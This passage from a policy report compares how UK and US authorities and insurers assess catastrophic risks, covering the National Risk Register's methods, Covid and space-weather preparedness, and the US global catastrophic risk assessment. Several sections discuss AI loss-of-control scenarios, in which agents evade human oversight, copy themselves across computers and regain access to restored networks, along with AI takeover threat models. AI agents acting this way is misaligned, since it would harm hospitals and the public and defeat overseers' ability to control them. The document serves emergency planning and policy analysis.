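None of this would let insurers set a price, because they would still have no estimate of how likely a loss is. For a permanent loss of control, which insurance cannot cover, even the estimate of the loss's size would mean little. Trout and colleagues think that loss of control and other society-wide AI risks need special arrangements, possibly including a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government support. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a larger market, but he and his colleagues concede that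 ordinary insurance will not be enough.

The present terrorism program would not pay for loss of control either, because the Act requires a person or group with a coercive purpose, and an AI system outside anyone's control has no such person behind it. Even when there is an attacker, proving it may take a long time. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) told Treasury in May that the source and motive of a cyberattack are often unclear at first, and asked for a rule that does not depend on identifying the attackers. A federal program for AI would need a similar rule, perhaps based on the size and type of the damage.

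### Congress and Treasury since the proposal

Congress has voted to extend the terrorism insurance program without adding anything on AI. The Senate passed its bill by unanimous consent on 28 September 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House passed it on 8 December and sent it to President Trump to sign. The bill, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), moves the program's expiry date from 2027 to 2034. Insurers wanted the extension early because a one-year policy that starts in February 2027 would outlast the current program.

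Treasury has not announced an AI data call, but it could try part of the idea without a new law. The Act lets it collect information on "such other matters as the Secretary considers appropriate" when it reviews the program. The next scenario could therefore involve terrorists using an AI model to attack many businesses at once. Collecting data on an AI failure without terrorists would be harder to justify under a law about terrorism, so a loss-of-control scenario would probably need new authority from Congress.

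## How the UK National Risk Register picks its risks

The British government writes scenarios for dozens of emergencies, from river floods to terrorist attacks, and scores each for both likelihood and harm. The US Treasury, by contrast, asks insurers each year what one imagined attack would cost, but not how likely it is. The full British results are in the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the National Risk Register is the public version. Both cover acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk and assesses chronic risks with a separate method.

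The current register, published on 14 July 2026, has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Seven of the risks are new, including interference in the democratic process and a cyber attack on water supplies. The government removed disruption of Russian gas supplies from the register because the UK now relies on them less, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026).

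### How a risk gets onto the register

Every risk has an owner, usually a government department. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the guide defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, and experts from industry, charities, universities and local services challenge the assessment. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes how chief scientific advisers and ministers then reviewed the results before signing them off.

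The likelihood score applies to a specific scenario rather than to the risk in general, so a department can change the score by changing the scenario. For example, a flood with a yearly chance of 1% has a 4.9% chance of happening at least once in five years, which scores 3. A worse flood on the same river, with a yearly chance of 0.2%, has a five-year chance of just under 1%, which scores 2.

The Lords committee described choosing a scenario between the worst possible and the most likely as a subjective judgement. The register's minimum likelihood is therefore set mostly by the phrase "highly unlikely", which has no number attached. The likelihood scale itself sets no minimum, because its lowest band covers anything below 0.2%. The 2026 edition has several risks in that band.

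### Converting the bands to yearly rates

The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario happens at least once within the planning horizon. The horizon is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. If q is the chance over a horizon of h years, and the risk is constant, the yearly chance is

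p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/h)

| Score | Chance within the horizon | Yearly chance, accidents and hazards | Yearly chance, malicious acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | Below 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |

The 2026 edition gives a pandemic a score of 4, so its yearly chance is between about 1% and 5.6%. At those rates, the chance of at least one such pandemic in 25 years is between 23% and 76%.

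The bottom band is so wide that a flood that happens once in 3,000 years and one that happens once in a million both score 1. The American limit on reactor core damage and most Dutch dike standards for large cities fall within this band, so the scale would be of little use to engineers who work with those standards.

Using two horizons on one chart also distorts comparisons. If a cyber attack and a flood each have a 1.5% chance of happening in a given year, the attack scores 3 because it is assessed over two years (a 3% chance), while the flood scores 4 because it is assessed over five (a 7% chance). A reader who wants to know which event is more likely next year has to convert the scores first, although the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the 2023 edition, presents the shared scale as a way to compare risks "like-for-like".

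The evidence behind the scores also differs by type of risk. For floods and accidents, departments can draw on data and models. For malicious acts, officials judge how much an attacker wants to act, how capable the attacker is and how vulnerable the targets are, then turn that judgement into a percentage. The register plots this percentage, which expresses a degree of belief, on the same chart as the frequencies for floods and accidents.

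### Seven kinds of harm

The impact score covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Human welfare includes deaths, injuries and evacuations. Behavioural impact includes public outrage.

Combining seven scores into one can make a disaster look minor when it is severe in only one respect. A dam collapse that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for each of the other six would average 1.6. Sir John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that an average of this kind was not meaningful. The 2026 guide describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences", which would give the dam collapse a much higher score.

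The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) also has a harm threshold. A risk qualifies only if it would have a substantial impact at a national level, and this threshold has no figure attached either.

### What a place on the register changes

Government planners look for consequences that many scenarios share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, and record the greatest plausible scale and duration of each. They then prepare for those consequences, whatever the cause, rather than writing a complete plan for each of the 87 risks.

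Suppose the register contained a chemical leak that would put 8,000 people in hospital and a heatwave that would put 5,000 there. Planners would prepare for 8,000. Adding a flood that would hospitalise 6,000 would not change the number of beds they need, but adding an epidemic that would hospitalise 20,000 would. Leaving out a risk does little damage if another scenario on the list calls for the same preparations. It matters much more if the missing risk would be larger than any other listed, or would require something that no other scenario does. The Cabinet Office relies on this reasoning when it says the assessment aims for a representative range of risks instead of a complete one.

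The scenarios also affect local planning. England has 38 Local Resilience Forums, which bring together the police, hospitals, councils and other responders. The forums receive the classified assessment and write their own registers. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for example, uses the same five likelihood bands.

Departments receive no automatic funding for the risks they own, but a risk's place on the register can help them get money. In the 2025 Spending Review, the Cabinet Office for the first time asked departments which of their bids would improve resilience to the risks in the classified assessment. It used the answers to advise the Treasury on priorities, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026).

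### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for emerging infectious diseases, which included new coronaviruses. Both scored 4 for likelihood. In the influenza scenario, up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. In the emerging diseases scenario, several thousand people had symptoms and up to 100 died. By January 2023, Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people in the UK, according to a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). That is about 2,000 times the maximum number of deaths in the emerging diseases scenario.

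The likelihood scores were reasonable, but officials had assumed that any severe pandemic would be influenza. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat, told the Lords committee that there had been "absolute consensus" on this.

In the 2023 register, the government defends its approach by arguing that any disease that spreads through the air has a lot in common with influenza, so a plan for one should largely work for the other. This is partly right, because the death toll from Covid-19 was well within the range for influenza, and hospitals and mortuaries need similar preparations for either disease. But the way to stop people from falling ill depends on the disease, and planners can't work it out from an estimate of how many people will fall ill.

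The government had some warning of what a coronavirus outbreak would require. In 2016 Exercise Alice simulated a large British outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Its lessons covered quarantine, protective equipment and plans for taking samples in the community. In March 2020 the UK stopped testing for Covid-19 in the community. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, attributed this to the government's failure to expand its own laboratories or bring in enough private ones.

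Influenza had one of the highest combined scores of any risk, but the government did not finish preparing for it either. Exercise Cygnus, also in 2016, simulated an influenza pandemic and concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe one. Karen Reddin, who took part, told the Lords committee that the government lacked the will to act on the lessons because the EU referendum and Brexit were competing for its attention.

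The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by a retired judge, published its first report in July 2024 and concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, focused on influenza and gave too little weight to preventing the spread of disease. The inquiry also called the structures for emergency planning "labyrinthine in their complexity". It recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios.

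### The 2021 reviews and the changes since

In December 2021, the Lords committee on extreme risks criticised the reliance on a single scenario for each risk. Three current and former government chief scientific advisers had told the committee that each risk could unfold in very different ways and suggested using several scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering also favoured a wider range of scenarios in its review of the method.

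The committee also criticised the horizon, which was then two years for every risk. Hargreaves argued that officials could give a more nuanced account of a risk over a short period. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser at the time, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee concluded that the assessment was biased against rare but severe risks. It also thought the chart of likelihood against impact could create false confidence, since some likelihood estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

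Another weakness was assessing risks one at a time. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, told the committee that 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, but 60% depended on infrastructure that was itself at risk. People who live on a hill can therefore lose power in a flood, and an assessment of the flood alone may miss this.

In the assessment behind the 2023 register, the government extended the horizon for accidents and natural hazards to five years, moved chronic risks into a separate process and replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario. It also declassified more of its assessment than ever before.

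The longer horizon has limited benefits. Moving from two years to five makes a rare event about 2.5 times as likely to happen within the horizon. Each band on the current scale begins at about five times the probability of the one below, so the event moves up at most one band. Other accidents and hazards become more likely by a similar factor, so their order changes little. The main benefit is for hazards that are getting worse, because assessors now have to consider three more years of change.

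The government has adopted multiple scenarios for only some risks. It adds scenarios where the impact or the planning would differ substantially, so the register has separate entries for floods from the sea, rivers and heavy rain. The 2026 pandemic entry still uses one scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen, though the guide warns that the real share could be higher or lower.

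The register now shows more of the uncertainty in its estimates. The 2026 edition puts the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Over five years, that is a yearly chance of 1 in 500 to more than 1 in 18. A range this wide is little help in ranking the risk, but it represents the uncertainty better than a single score would.

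*Are we ready?*, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's report of 16 November 2026, found that most resilience plans are out of date because they still deal with a single crisis, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, rather than several that happen together or trigger each other.

### Severe space weather

The register includes some disasters that no living person has experienced at full strength. Severe space weather, for example, has been on it since 2011. Eruptions on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field, send unexpected currents through power lines and disrupt satellites and radio. The largest such storm on record, the Carrington event of September 1859, gave telegraph operators electric shocks and started small fires.

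The register's reasonable worst-case scenario for severe space weather is one to two weeks of extreme solar activity, with at least one event about as strong as the Carrington event. In the UK, this could disrupt air travel for several weeks and cause local power cuts, some of which could last for months if transformers were damaged. The government puts the likelihood at 5–25% over five years, or about 1–5.6% a year.

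The number of direct hits is a poor guide to how often the Sun produces storms of that size, because a similar one missed the Earth in July 2012. Counting only the one hit in the 168 years from 1859 to 2026 gives a yearly chance of about 0.6%, or 3% over five years, which would score 3 instead of 4. Assessors also have evidence from smaller storms, including one in 1989 that left six million people in Canada without electricity for nine hours. The Met Office, which is responsible for the assessment, consults a standing group of outside experts to interpret this evidence.

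The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, reported in March 2026 on what the government had done since adding space weather to the register. Forecasting was the strongest part of that work. In 2014 the Met Office opened a space weather centre, which is staffed around the clock and respected by forecasters abroad. The UK has also committed about £300 million to a European satellite, due for launch in 2031, that should improve warnings. The electricity industry has installed more resilient transformers since 2003.

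Planning for the response was much weaker. In 2023 the energy department, which then coordinated the work, asked other departments for summaries of their plans for 14 sectors and received six. Only the aviation summary described planning specific to space weather. The other five described general emergency plans or plans for power cuts. The department separately found that the electricity industry had plans for space weather.

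The register's focus on common consequences encourages general plans, which can work well because a hospital without power needs a generator whatever caused the power cut. But forecasters can usually predict where an ordinary storm will hit, whereas they can reliably estimate the strength of a solar eruption only about half an hour before it arrives. The National Audit Office saw no evidence that departments with general plans had checked whether those plans would suit space weather. An exercise in July 2024 showed that the government had no arrangements for notifying Local Resilience Forums of a severe event.

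Giving each risk to a department also left gaps. Particles from the Sun can cause errors in computer chips, which almost every sector uses. In August 2023, officials began looking for a policy team to take charge of this problem, and by March 2026 none had agreed. The energy department had the equivalent of one half-time employee working on coordination before the science department took it over in 2025. The science department has since raised this to two full-time staff.

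The government has also never set a target for protection against space weather comparable to the Dutch limits for dikes, and it does not know how much it spends in total. A rough version of van Dantzig's comparison is still possible. In 2022 the Met Office estimated, with great uncertainty, that a Carrington-sized storm would cost the UK about £9 billion. With a yearly chance of 1% to 5.6%, the average loss is between £90 million and about £500 million a year. Even at the lower figure, spending an extra £10 million a year on preparation would pay for itself if it reduced the expected damage by about 11%.

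Recent storms have been too mild to test the plans properly. In December 2024 officials postponed a series of larger exercises because departments had made too little progress on their response plans. The National Audit Office recommended a simulation with industry and local responders within three years. Based on the government's estimate, the chance of a severe storm in that time is 3% to 16%.

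## AI in the UK's risk assessments

The National Risk Register has an entry for severe space weather, with a scenario, a likelihood score and a department in charge, but it has never had one for AI. Since 2023 the government has classed AI as a chronic risk, a continuing problem that does harm gradually, rather than an emergency. By October 2026, however, ministers were preparing for emergencies involving AI agents.

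### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The 2023 and 2025 registers named AI as a chronic risk. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published on 8 July 2025, gave it a four-page entry alongside 25 other risks, such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance and fraud. The July 2026 register still treats AI as chronic.

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed a new method for the analysis. They judged that probability-based estimates work less well for "systemic and enduring" risks, so they instead reviewed research, held workshops about possible futures and mapped which risks could make others worse.

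| | Acute risk on the register | AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Reasonable worst case | Short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties |
| Likelihood | Score from 1 to 5 | None |
| Impact | Score from 1 to 5 | None |
| Years ahead | Two or five | 20 or more, in a suggested exercise |

The exercise is for businesses and public bodies. Participants choose several chronic risks, write a short scenario that combines them, and work out the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. In the worked example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe, and firms cannot find enough skilled people to defend against them. The long horizon addresses Vallance's complaint that a two-year outlook gives the wrong answer. But a hospital manager who finished the exercise would still have no official estimate of the number of patients or the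 length of power cut to prepare for.

The AI entry focuses on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable models that can do many kinds of task. Much of it concerns harms that grow as more people use AI: biased decisions, loss of privacy, job losses that shrink the tax base, wider inequality and higher energy use. It also covers criminals using AI for fraud or to produce child sexual abuse material, and an arms race that could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

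The entry doesn't mention loss of control. It includes a warning that AI could advance faster than safety measures, and it lists the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, among its examples of mitigation. But it doesn't describe what might happen if the safety measures failed. A diagram of connected risks links AI to two kinds of emergency, both involving a human attacker: cyber attacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

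The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which can last until mid-2029. That may be often enough for biodiversity loss or an ageing population, but the length of task that AI agents can do alone will grow more than a hundredfold in four years if it keeps doubling every seven months.

In July 2026 the Government Office for Science also produced five scenarios for how AI might develop, so that officials could test policies against them (Aldane 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). The register's scenarios, by contrast, are meant to help people prepare for an emergency.

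### AI inside other risks

The 2026 register covers AI through the risks already on it. The UK Government's guide requires the owner of each acute risk to show, at every update, how chronic risks such as AI contribute to it and make it worse. According to the guide, AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, make them faster and more efficient, and enable less skilled people to carry them out. The owner of the biological attacks entry would likewise have to consider whether AI could help someone design a weapon.

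This is a sensible way to keep old scenarios up to date. But each owner considers how AI changes a risk they are already responsible for, so an emergency that began with an AI system acting on its own might not fall to any of them.

The new risk of "digital resilience failure" comes closest. It is based on the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed millions of Windows computers. The register rates it 4 out of 5 for both likelihood and impact. Its inclusion shows that the government will plan for a serious accidental software failure. But the guide presents it as a result of dependence on vulnerable technology and does not connect it with AI agents that escape supervision.

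### What ministers told Parliament

On 20 February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government kept all the register's risks under review, but did not say whether it would include these scenarios. He also said that the technology department had its own AI risk register, which included them.

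So officials had already written such scenarios, but in a document with much less influence over emergency planning. Local Resilience Forums work from the national assessment, so a scenario in one department's register may help that department without being seen by hospitals or councils.

The same day, the technology department was asked how the government coordinated preparedness for loss of control. Narayan (2026), a junior minister there, answered on 5 March in *Artificial Intelligence*. He said that many experts took the possibility seriously, and cited the AI Security Institute's research on whether models could evade human control and the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI follow human goals. This work aims to understand or prevent loss of control. He did not name a body that would coordinate the response if prevention failed.

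That February, MPs were also examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. Narayan shared their concerns about AI but declined to single it out in the duties to report incidents, because the Bill did not specify any other risk factor either, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*.

### Planning for AI agents

The government had changed its position by 12 October 2026, when it announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives the reason that such an incident "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Ministers would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.

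Near-miss reports would be particularly useful for AI. Serious losses of control are too rare to provide a record, but when an agent gets past a restriction and stops before doing damage, investigators can study how the safeguard failed. The number of reports would be harder to interpret, because it could rise when agents behave worse or when companies monitor them better.

The government also said it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks. It named loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", as one of these risks. A week later, on 19 October, it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government will set out the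 details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads a new government clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Critics can fairly object to that breadth, but a power that applied only within the UK would miss the American and Chinese companies that develop most of the leading models.

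The October announcement attributed wider work on AI to a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce but did not describe the taskforce's duties. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. He told MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways people could not be sure of controlling. The AI Security Institute had briefed him in a letter, which he asked it to publish. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

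A committee under the prime minister could provide the coordination that Narayan's answer in March had lacked. But most of the specific measures Burnham set out that day deal with cyber attacks. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered one, and the attack's speed and nature suggested to him that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI, using AI for cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government scheduled a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December.

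### Whether AI is a chronic risk

The chronic label suits most of the risks in the 2025 entry. If AI replaced 50,000 office workers a year for a decade, the country would change a great deal, but no single day would require an emergency response. The same is true of biased decisions and falling trust in the news. A worst-case scenario with a five-year likelihood score would add little to the study of such problems.

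There is also a good argument that AI causes sudden harm through other risks. If criminals use AI to attack a government department, the attack already falls under cyber risks, and a separate entry for AI would largely repeat the cyber entry. The victims need the same help whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code.

This argument is weaker for loss of control. The score for a cyber attack depends on the attacker's intentions and abilities, but an AI agent that breaks into a network to help it finish an ordinary task has no hostile sponsor for officials to assess. It would also be hard to choose between the register's two planning horizons. Officials assess accidents over five years and malicious threats over two. Loss of control would usually be an accident, but its likelihood could change as quickly as that of a malicious threat. If the yearly chance of a serious incident were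 0.1% now and doubled every year, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3% over two years and 3% over five.

The government can also point out that its plans for common consequences apply whatever the cause. A hospital that loses its computers needs paper records and extra staff, whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent disabled them. That is largely right for looking after patients, but Covid-19 showed that stopping the cause is a different problem.

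After the 2024 outage, the supplier withdrew its faulty update and technicians repaired the affected machines. An AI agent outside human control could still be active during repairs, and might break back into machines that had just been restored. Responders would have to identify the model, reach its developer, and persuade cloud companies in several countries to shut down any copies, which are steps that an ordinary plan for a power cut does not include.

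The speed at which an AI agent could spread makes responding harder. Under the Bill, organisations must report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an agent copied itself to one new computer every two hours, and each copy did the same, a single copy would become 4,096 by the reporting deadline. Real agents might spread far more slowly, or not at all, but a response that begins with a report the next day depends on this.

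Some of the necessary steps may also need new legal powers. Computer Weekly reports that 11 MPs support an amendment that would let a minister switch off data centres or AI systems that pose a significant risk, including AI that escapes human oversight. The government has not endorsed the amendment. Peers have called for similar emergency powers, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). A minister could use such a power on a data centre in Britain, but an AI agent might be running elsewhere, and the shutdown could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the same data centre. Officials would do better to work out those trade-offs before an emergency.

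An incident of this kind would be an acute risk under the government's definitions. AI could stay on the chronic list for its gradual effects and also have an acute entry for an agent incident. Similarly, climate change is a chronic risk, while the floods and heatwaves it makes worse have their own entries on the register. Antimicrobial resistance is also chronic, and outbreaks of infectious disease are acute.

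The register could include such an AI incident even though nobody knows how likely it is, because it already includes a digital outage with a very wide likelihood range. A similar range for AI would be a poor basis for ranking the incident against floods, but planners could still prepare a response.

Ministers may also worry that an entry would commit them to the most extreme predictions. In September 2026 Narayan, by then minister for AI, said that he took warnings from staff at AI companies seriously and was concerned about models that go beyond what people ask of them. But he described the "logical loops" needed to reach an existential outcome as "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Someone who agrees with him could still want a scenario on the register, because a reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely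 extremes, and emergency services could do little about a permanent loss of control anyway.

A more useful scenario would be an AI agent that spreads through the computers of several hospital groups and keeps regaining access for a week, until its developer and the cloud companies cut it off. Planners could work out how many operations the hospitals would cancel, who would contact the developer, and who could order a shutdown. RAND's war games on loss of control are one model for rehearsing these decisions. Officials would need to test several durations, as with an insurance scenario.

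The government leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the published register, according to the register's guide. The classified assessment may therefore contain an AI scenario, but Jarvis did not hint at one when asked, and the work on agent incidents in October appeared to be at an early stage.

An entry in the register would not guarantee a good plan, as the unfinished preparations for influenza showed, and the October measures show that ministers can start planning without an entry. But the register does give risks some protection against a change of priorities, because each has an owner and is reassessed at every update. The loss-of-control scenarios that Jarvis mentioned in February had no such protection. In July the government disbanded the technology department that held them, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

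## The US assessment of global catastrophic risks

British ministers decide whether to include an AI emergency in the National Risk Register, but in the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess threats to human civilisation, including those from new technologies. The first assessment covered AI alongside nuclear war and supervolcanoes, but its table of ways to reduce each risk lists response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI.

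### What Congress asked for

The Act became law on 23 December 2022 and is now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither definition specifies a number of deaths or amount of damage.

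The Act also defines the threats that officials must study, using a lower harm threshold. A threat can qualify if it might cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Read literally, this wording would include an AI agent that shut down the American power grid for a month, even if engineers later regained control.

The US assessment sets no minimum likelihood, so officials must list even threats that "may have very low likelihood", which the UK register leaves out as highly unlikely extremes. The US planning horizon is 30 years, compared with two or five in the UK. Without a minimum likelihood, the length of the horizon doesn't exclude any threat and only sets the period for which experts estimate the risk.

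The Act's examples of global catastrophic risks are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. It doesn't name AI. Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) treated AI as the emerging technology and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. AI was therefore included because it fitted the Act's wording, without anyone first having to show that an AI catastrophe was likely.

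The report was due by December 2023 but came out roughly ten months late, about two weeks before Pielke (2024) discussed it in *Global Existential Risks* on 13 November 2024. The next report is due by December 2033.

### Six hazards compared

The table shows what Willis and colleagues concluded about each hazard. The third column converts their figures into a chance over the Act's 30 years, assuming that the yearly chance stays constant.

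| Hazard | Likelihood | Chance over 30 years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supereruption | About once in 15,000 years | 0.2% | Clear geological record, with gaps |
| Asteroid 30 m wide (destroys a city-sized area) | Once in 100 years | 26% | Geological record and observations of asteroids |
| Asteroid 300 m wide (a country-sized area) | Once in 100,000 years | 0.03% | Same |
| Asteroid 3,000 m wide (global devastation) | Once in 10 million years | 0.0003% | Same |
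| Nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% this century | Negligible to about 38% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Below 1% | No figure | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | No figure | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

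Even the geological figures are less precise than they look. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, each at least a hundred times the size of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. That count is a minimum, because erosion and burial destroy the traces. The most recent was at Taupō in New Zealand 26,000 years ago. If supereruptions occur every 15,000 years on average, there is about an 18% chance of a gap at least that long, so the gap is consistent with the estimate but only weak evidence for it.

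Willis and colleagues judged consequences under four headings: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability". The last draws on the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes people's control over their own environment. They looked beyond deaths because they thought a disaster could be catastrophic without killing a large share of humanity. A harm threshold based only on deaths could miss a loss of control in which AI systems took over most important decisions and people could not take them back, because few people might die.

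### Storylines instead of probabilities

Willis and colleagues explain that they did not centre their report on probabilities because the evidence for many of these risks is too thin. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes that could lead to extreme climate change. Asking experts for estimates in a structured way can sometimes make up for missing data, but the researchers doubted it would work for risks this new or poorly understood.

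Their other reason is that the six hazards are too different to rank on one scale. The chance of an asteroid strike is estimated from physics and astronomy, while the chance of nuclear war depends on what a few leaders decide. They think comparing the two directly would be more misleading than informative.

They used storylines instead. A storyline traces how a disaster would unfold, from its cause through each later step to the harm, and notes how well scientists understand each step. Planners can then look for places to intervene. The report's example is a solar storm that damages the power grid:

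1. People could avoid the danger by giving up electricity, which would cost far too much.
2. Grid operators could install controls that switch equipment off automatically when a warning arrives.
3. They could keep spare high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make, or build small local grids.
4. If the power still failed, stores of food and supplies would keep people going until it returned.

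None of these steps requires anyone to agree on how often such storms happen. However, the method shows an official with a fixed budget for asteroid detection and AI safety where to intervene in each storyline, but not which risk deserves more money. Probabilities can also convey the quality of the evidence, as the UK register's wide range for a digital outage does.

Besides storylines, the Act asked for estimates for individual threats and an estimate of total risk over 30 years. Officials may skip the estimate for a particular threat where it is not "reasonably feasible and credible", but the Act attaches no such condition to the estimate of total risk. The assessment's summary gives no figure for that total and concludes only that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade.

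### Low confidence and low probability

In a footnote, Willis and colleagues warn against treating low confidence as low probability. Low confidence in an estimate means that new evidence could easily change it, in either direction. TEPCO made the mistake they warn against when it distrusted the estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami and carried on as if the chance were zero.

The chapter on AI says there is "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity in the next 30 years, and describes such scenarios as thought exercises rather than concerns based on evidence. By the report's own rule, this describes the evidence, not the odds, but a busy official could easily make the same mistake here and read it as "this won't happen before 2054". The chapter also calls the likelihood over a century unknowable and cites surveys in which AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome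 a small but real chance.

The 30-year statement has thin support. Its footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models' abilities emerge suddenly, neither of which is a study of takeover. The researchers also ran their literature searches on 11 September 2023. If the length of task that AI agents can do alone has kept doubling every seven months since then, it is now nearly fifty times as long. A ten-year cycle is much too slow for AI, though it is reasonable for supervolcanoes.

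The chapter raises a good question: if people lost control of a very capable AI, what would the system have to do to cause a catastrophe? The storyline method is well suited to answering this, but the chapter applies it to smaller failures instead. In one storyline, attackers send fake discount offers that persuade people to use electricity at the busiest time of day. This misleads the AI that helps run the grid, and the power fails across a wide area, including at hospitals.

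### The "not applicable" entry

The assessment sorts precautions by when they take effect. Some make a disaster less likely, some interrupt it as it develops, some limit the damage, and some help people respond and recover. Willis and colleagues list the following precautions for three of the hazards.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Supervolcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it less likely | Develop safe systems, or pause development until safety protocols exist | Reduce tensions and arsenals | No credible options |
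| Interrupt it | Human oversight, monitoring, the ability to roll systems back | Attack enemy weapons, missile defence | No credible options |
| Limit the damage | Blank | Shelters, evacuation | Warnings, evacuation |
| Respond and recover | "Not applicable" | Stores of food and medicine, plans to keep government running | Disaster recovery, shared warnings |

Nobody knows how to stop a supereruption, so the planners concentrate on surviving one. For AI, the table lists only prevention. The stated reason is "uncertainty about potential pathways and outcomes". According to the chapter, AI could cause a catastrophe in so many undefined ways that reviewing how society might recover from each would be impractical.

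The justification must be uncertainty about the outcomes rather than the odds, because estimates of the odds of nuclear war run from negligible to over 80% and the report still recommends storing food. Physicists know what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but nobody knows what an uncontrolled AI would do. This argument is serious because a plan has to prepare for something in particular. A government that planned for an undefined catastrophe might spend a lot of money and gain only false confidence.

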